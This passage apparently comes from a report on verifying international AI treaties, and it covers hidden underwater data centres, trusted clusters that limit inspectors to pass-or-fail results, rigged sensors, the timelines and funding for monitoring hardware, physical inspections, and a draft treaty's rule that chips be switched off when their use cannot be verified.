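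A state could also hide a large data centre underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience with such projects, so a state that hired one would create more potential whistleblowers.

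### Spying by inspectors

Shavit proposes keeping a state's secrets from the inspectors by using a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers with no outside connection. The inspected state brings in its records, the computers run the tests, and only the pass-or-fail results leave the cluster. A million such results would take up about 125 kilobytes, while one copy of a large model may take up terabytes. But even one result could matter if it revealed that a rival's model had a particular military ability.

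The inspected state will want to read the test programs first, in case they are designed to steal information. But the more it knows about the tests, the easier it is to forge a record that passes them. The IAEA keeps some of its methods secret for this reason. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests and hiding others. The inspected state would then have to accept some programs it hadn't read, but physical limits would restrict what could leave the room.

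Taps and sensors create a similar risk, because one side could rig them to spy on or sabotage the other's chips. Both sides could agree on a simple design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Representatives of the host country could accompany inspectors on visits, as they do in nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union and the United States even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so a state might also accept having to disclose its data centres.

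### The time needed to build the equipment

In early 2025, most of the technical problems that Baker and colleagues listed were receiving little or no work. They knew of $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Developers would have to build prototypes, let expert attackers test them and then manufacture the hardware in large numbers. Baker and colleagues prefer external devices for older chips, because waiting for secure features in new chips would leave existing ones unmonitored for years.

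Inspectors could visit known data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. If states needed an agreement before better equipment was ready, they could combine visits with whistleblower programmes and intelligence, though they might still miss a well-hidden project.

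A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter. It provides for re-running declared work, but if the available methods can't show that chips are avoiding forbidden work, their owners must switch them off and let inspectors check that they stay off. This requires much less new technology. But at $30,000 a chip, a state that had to switch off 100,000 of them would leave $3 billion worth of hardware idle.
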